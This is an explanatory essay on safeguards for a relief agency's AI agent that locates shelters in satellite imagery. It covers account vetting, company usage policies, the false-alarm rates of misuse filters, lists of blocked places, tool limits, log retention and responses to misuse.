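The relief agency keeps the shelter detector on its own computers and answers questions through an agent, which gives it controls that a licence would not. It knows who the user is before they type anything, and it can refuse requests, leave detail out of answers, keep records and close accounts.

### Who gets an account

The agency can vet users of the service as it would vet applicants for a download. Wrongly approving someone usually does less harm with the service, because the user has to keep coming back, whereas someone who has downloaded a file can use it forever. If the agency's staff notice one harmful question in ten, they will catch a harmful user after ten such questions on average. But even the first answer could do serious harm, for example by giving the position of a camp.

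Companies with far more customers check them less. Via Satellite's *Planet is Building an Agentic Geospatial AI Query* (2026) reported that Planet Labs is building an agent that can answer questions such as where new construction sites are appearing in Florida. Planet wants it to serve people who aren't geospatial experts, such as insurance adjusters. In May 2026 the agent was in private beta with a waitlist, according to Planet's *Webinar Q&A & Resources* (2026).

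Planet's *Privacy Policy* says the company screens users against sanctions and restricted-party lists. That could stop a sanctioned company that signs up under its own name, but the armed group near Varrow may not be on any list. In *Ethics*, Planet promises "reasonable, good-faith efforts" to review who its customers in general are and how they might use the data, although its starting point is to "default to yes".

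Google includes its agent, Ask Google Earth, in its subscription plans, with "limited access" on the lowest and "highest access" on the top one (Google). In its June documentation, Google restricts the agent to projects in the United States (Google). In July, Google (2026) was still showing the agent's terms only to "trusted testers". The plans differ in price and features, and none requires customers to say what they want the agent for.

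### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most specific rules about location of any large AI company. Users may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent" by monitoring where they are, whether in real time or from past data. The policy gives "battlefield management" as one example of this, and separate clauses ban software for weapons targeting and interference with military bases. It allows aggregated analysis and journalism that serve none of the banned purposes. Anthropic can agree on different limits with government customers.

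OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". In its principles for such work, OpenAI refuses to support "mass domestic surveillance", which it defines as a government's surveillance of people within its own jurisdiction, so this clause doesn't cover surveillance of people abroad. Uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", but they get closer scrutiny, and people must keep appropriate judgement over the use of force.

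Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". It has no clause on military use, and Google may make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. Planet works with defence and intelligence agencies, but promises to suspend or drop customers who use its images for "the intentional targeting of civilians". Its privacy principle is about its customers and users and doesn't mention the people in the images.

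These rules fit the Varrow case badly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's privacy clauses protect individuals, while a question about how many shelters are in a valley doesn't identify anyone and could pass for aggregated analysis. An armed group that asks it in order to attack is certainly breaking the clauses against violence, but the company sees only the question. The rules give the company grounds to close an account once it learns the purpose, though they are much less help in discovering it.

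One question can also fall under several sets of rules. Planet's agent runs on models from Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic's policy also covers the end users of products built on its models. If the relief agency builds its agent on such a model, it has to make sure the agent complies. Privacy International wants harmonised approaches to risk assessment and mitigation for AI that works out where photographs were taken. A similar argument applies here, because a user refused by one company may find that another has no matching rule.

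### Screening a million requests

Most large services run software that looks for forbidden requests, but even good software has trouble when such requests are rare. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and use a filter that catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
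| Total | 50 | 999,950 |
| Flagged | 45 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 5 | About 989,950 |

The share of alarms that are true is

*P* = *sh* / (*sh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

where *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags. Here *P* is 0.45 per cent, or about one alarm in 223. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 840 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. For half the alarms to be true, the filter could wrongly flag only one harmless request in 22,000.

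False alarms are more common for rescuers, journalists and researchers, because they ask about the same camps, roads and ruins as an attacker would. If they send 2 per cent of the million requests and the filter flags 30 per cent of theirs, they account for 6,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. A service that refused every flagged request would turn away 30 per cent of the requests from the users who most urgently need answers.

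When a request sets off an alarm, a service can do better by giving less detail. The relief agency could send the district total at once and the exact positions after a colleague has reviewed the request. This lets a rescue team keep working, although a team that needs the positions still has to wait.

Vetting accounts helps more. If the service checks the organisations behind those 20,000 requests and exempts them from the filter, the false alarms fall to about 4,000. Only one in 90 of the remaining alarms is true, but the filter no longer obstructs the vetted organisations. The exemption should cover only the regions and tasks each organisation applied for, and someone should still review a sample of the exempt requests afterwards, because a thief with a stolen password would also be exempt.

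Some AI companies already do this in other fields. Anthropic accepts applications for "adjusted safeguards" where its filters cover risky but legitimate work, and names programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to specific partners. Neither company's policy mentions a programme for people who use satellite images to investigate war crimes or plan relief.

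The relief agency could handle false alarms much more easily. With 5,000 requests a month from known colleagues, the same filter would raise about 50, which one person could check in an afternoon.

### A purpose spread over many requests

The filter in that example judges each request separately. Google's examples of what users can ask its agent include "Plot all utility poles within my selected polygon" and which bus stops lie near a chosen point. There is no reason to flag either request, but a person's purpose may show only in what they ask over weeks, or in how they combine the answers with information from elsewhere.

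Suppose one user in 20,000 intends harm, and such a user is twice as likely as an honest one to ask a certain kind of question. After one question of that kind, the chance that the user intends harm is only one in 10,000. Ten such questions, if independent, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 5 per cent. That is high enough to justify phoning the user but far too low to justify closing the account.

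In practice the questions aren't independent. An engineer planning water deliveries asks about the tracks, the wells and the slope of the ground because all three matter to the same job, so the reviewer learns much less from ten questions than the multiplication implies. To review whole accounts, the service also has to keep everyone's questions long enough to compare them, and it still can't review what users read elsewhere.

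### Lists of blocked places

The agency could instead refuse all questions about certain places. Its software would then need a list of those places, and anyone who stole the list would learn where people are hiding. Refusals can also reveal a place, much as blurred patches on a map do, so the agency would have to block a large region around each place, as in Orvane.

The agency should keep the list out of the model's instructions, because the model may repeat them. A separate program can compare each request with the list and return only yes or no.

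If a company runs the service, the agency has to tell the company where people are hiding before the company can block those places, and the people hiding there should have a say in whether their location is shared. The list of blocked places also can't cover anyone who has only just fled, and entries go out of date when a camp moves.

When an agent refuses a search, openly saying so and giving a phone number for urgent cases is safer than reporting that it found nothing. A rescuer could take a false report to mean that nobody in the area needs help. Planet warns users of its own agent that searches of large areas are not exhaustive and can't rule anything out, but people in a hurry may forget such warnings.

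A better default is to withhold the shelter detector from all unvetted users for every location, so the agency doesn't need a list. A refusal about the valley near Varrow then looks the same as a refusal about an empty desert.

### Limiting the tools and the answer

In their September 2026 review, Subramanian and Jain propose controls for AI agents that work with maps and location data. To prevent misuse of tools, they suggest listing the tools an agent may call, setting permissions by the user's role, and monitoring every call. They also suggest writing a dataset's conditions of use in a form that software can enforce when a request arrives, and releasing sensitive data as totals by default.

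These ideas are sensible, but there is very little evidence that they work. Subramanian and Jain mark eight of the ten controls in their main table as not tested in the field or not validated. The other two adapt established methods for checking maps, such as testing whether errors cluster in certain neighbourhoods, and neither would stop a harmful request. Subramanian and Jain say that their worked example, an agent that plans routes in a flood, is an illustration and that nobody has deployed it.

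For the relief agency, the controls might look like this.

| User | Tools | Newest image | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Flood and land-cover maps | Three months old | District totals |
| Vetted relief agency | Shelter detector, in approved districts | A week old | Totals for each valley |
| Delivery team | Shelter detector, on its own route | The latest | Exact positions |

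The limits should be in the tools and the data, where the model can't override them. Li's experiment with false map records supports this by analogy. None of the six ways Li tried of instructing models when to trust the image over the records restored their accuracy to what it was without records. Software that withheld the risky types of record before the models saw them worked much better. On questions with a planted false record, it raised accuracy to over 90 per cent for all three models, from between 37 and 72 per cent when they saw all the records.

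Li was studying errors, not misuse, but in both cases a model can't use information that its tools don't provide. The experiment also shows that a filter can fail when the records it permits are false. Li's filter permitted records of car parks, and false ones still misled the models 83 to 92 per cent of the time.

Current products also limit what users can get, but these limits are features of early products more than safeguards. Planet's agent uses images at 3 to 5 metre resolution, with a delay of days, and relies by default on mosaics that merge a month of pictures. Google's agent returns at most 500 results per query and, in the June version, did not let users export them. Planet has already said that it may offer newer images, so nobody can count on the delay to protect a camp.

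Limits also have to cover everything the user receives. Planet's agent embeds satellite images in its reports, and any logged-in user with the link to a shared report can read it. If the relief agency's agent rounds a position to the nearest valley but attaches the picture it came from, the user can still work out the exact position from the picture.

### What to log, and for how long

A useful log records the account, the time, the question, the answer and any refusal. It also has to include each tool the agent called and each image it fetched, because the agent may search a wider area than the user asked about.

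Such a log is dangerous to keep because, as Subramanian and Jain warn, someone could use it to reconstruct the movements that the privacy controls are meant to hide. In one week of the Kelvarra flood, the agency's staff might ask 360 questions about 120 villages and 40 about a wooded ridge where the map shows no houses. Anyone who read the log would know to look at the ridge, even with every name removed. Google disconnects queries from users' accounts before its human reviewers read them, which protects the person asking but not a place named in the question.

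Most proposals, including Subramanian and Jain's, favour making logs less precise or restricting access to them. Subramanian and Jain know of no test of how well these measures work against a determined adversary. The agency could combine them by keeping two logs. One would hold the account, the type of request, the decision and a large region for a year. The other would hold the exact questions, places and answers, encrypted, for 90 days.

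The 90 days come from a rough estimate of how long misuse takes to surface. If that is *m* days on average, and discovery is equally likely on any day until it happens, the chance that records kept for *T* days still exist when someone needs them is

1 − *e*^(−*T*/*m*)

With an average of 30 days, a 30-day log would still exist in 63 per cent of cases and a 90-day log in 95 per cent. Keeping records for 180 days instead of 90 would add less than 5 percentage points and double the amount of data a thief could steal. The agency should replace the 30-day average with one from its own cases once it has some.

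Planet, by contrast, keeps users' questions and selected areas until the user deletes them or closes the account. It then removes them from its active systems within 30 days and from backups within 90, unless the law or an investigation requires it to keep them longer. Anthropic and Google, which supply its models, may keep their own copies for a limited time to detect abuse. A relief worker's question about a hidden camp could therefore be stored by three companies.

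Very few people should be able to read the exact log. The agency could require two named staff members to open it together, for a stated case, and record each time they do. Developers who want to improve the agent and outside auditors can use the less precise log.

Governments may demand access too. Planet's policy allows it to disclose information in response to a court order or subpoena. In Kelvarra, where some of the police sympathise with the militia, a lawful demand could be as dangerous as a theft. The agency can't be forced to hand over records it has deleted on schedule, which is another reason for a short retention period.

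Providers can't always monitor the uses with the most serious consequences. OpenAI accepts that it may have limited visibility into highly sensitive government work. For high-risk deployments, it wants government officials with the authority and expertise to oversee how agencies use its models, possibly along with audit logs and software that detects misuse.

### Responding to misuse

Suppose someone uses a partner charity's account at three in the morning to request the exact position of every shelter near Varrow, although the charity has no delivery planned. The person on duty should suspend the account, preserve its records and phone the charity on a number the agency already has. The request may have an innocent explanation, such as a team that set off early.

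If nobody at the charity sent the request, the agency should use the log to find out which positions the stranger received. It should first tell the families' representatives, so that the families can decide whether to move. It shouldn't wait for the investigation to finish, because it may never learn who sent the request, and the stranger will still have the positions after the account is closed.

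Next, it should warn the image supplier, the model provider and any other agency whose systems the same password might open. Once it knows how the stranger got in, it can publish an account of the incident that leaves out the location.

Suspicion is often weaker than in this example, so the response can be milder. Anthropic may warn users or slow their access before suspending or terminating an account. Planet reserves the right to decide whether a customer has targeted civilians "upon a complete review of all available sources of information". Such a review is fair to the customer but could take weeks, so the supplier needs a way to pause access in the meantime.

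Any of these steps can affect the wrong person. OpenAI lets users appeal, and Subramanian and Jain suggest a formal process for disputes, with named people to decide them and a record of each correction. During a flood, appeals must be decided within hours. The agency should also make its public flood map available without an account, so that a suspended rescue team can still use it.

### Agents that run elsewhere

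Planet is exploring ways to let customers' own agents call its tools. Planet would then see which images an agent requested, but it might not see the user's question or what the agent did with the result. The relief agency would be in the same position if it opened its detector to other people's agents.

None of the controls described here work on an agent that a user runs on their own machine with images from elsewhere, because there is no account to suspend or log to read. Capable models are free to download, and the Sentinel satellites photograph the valley near Varrow every few days. The controls on the agency's service protect only what the agency alone can supply: its 30-centimetre image, its traced shelters, and whatever its detector finds that a general model would miss.
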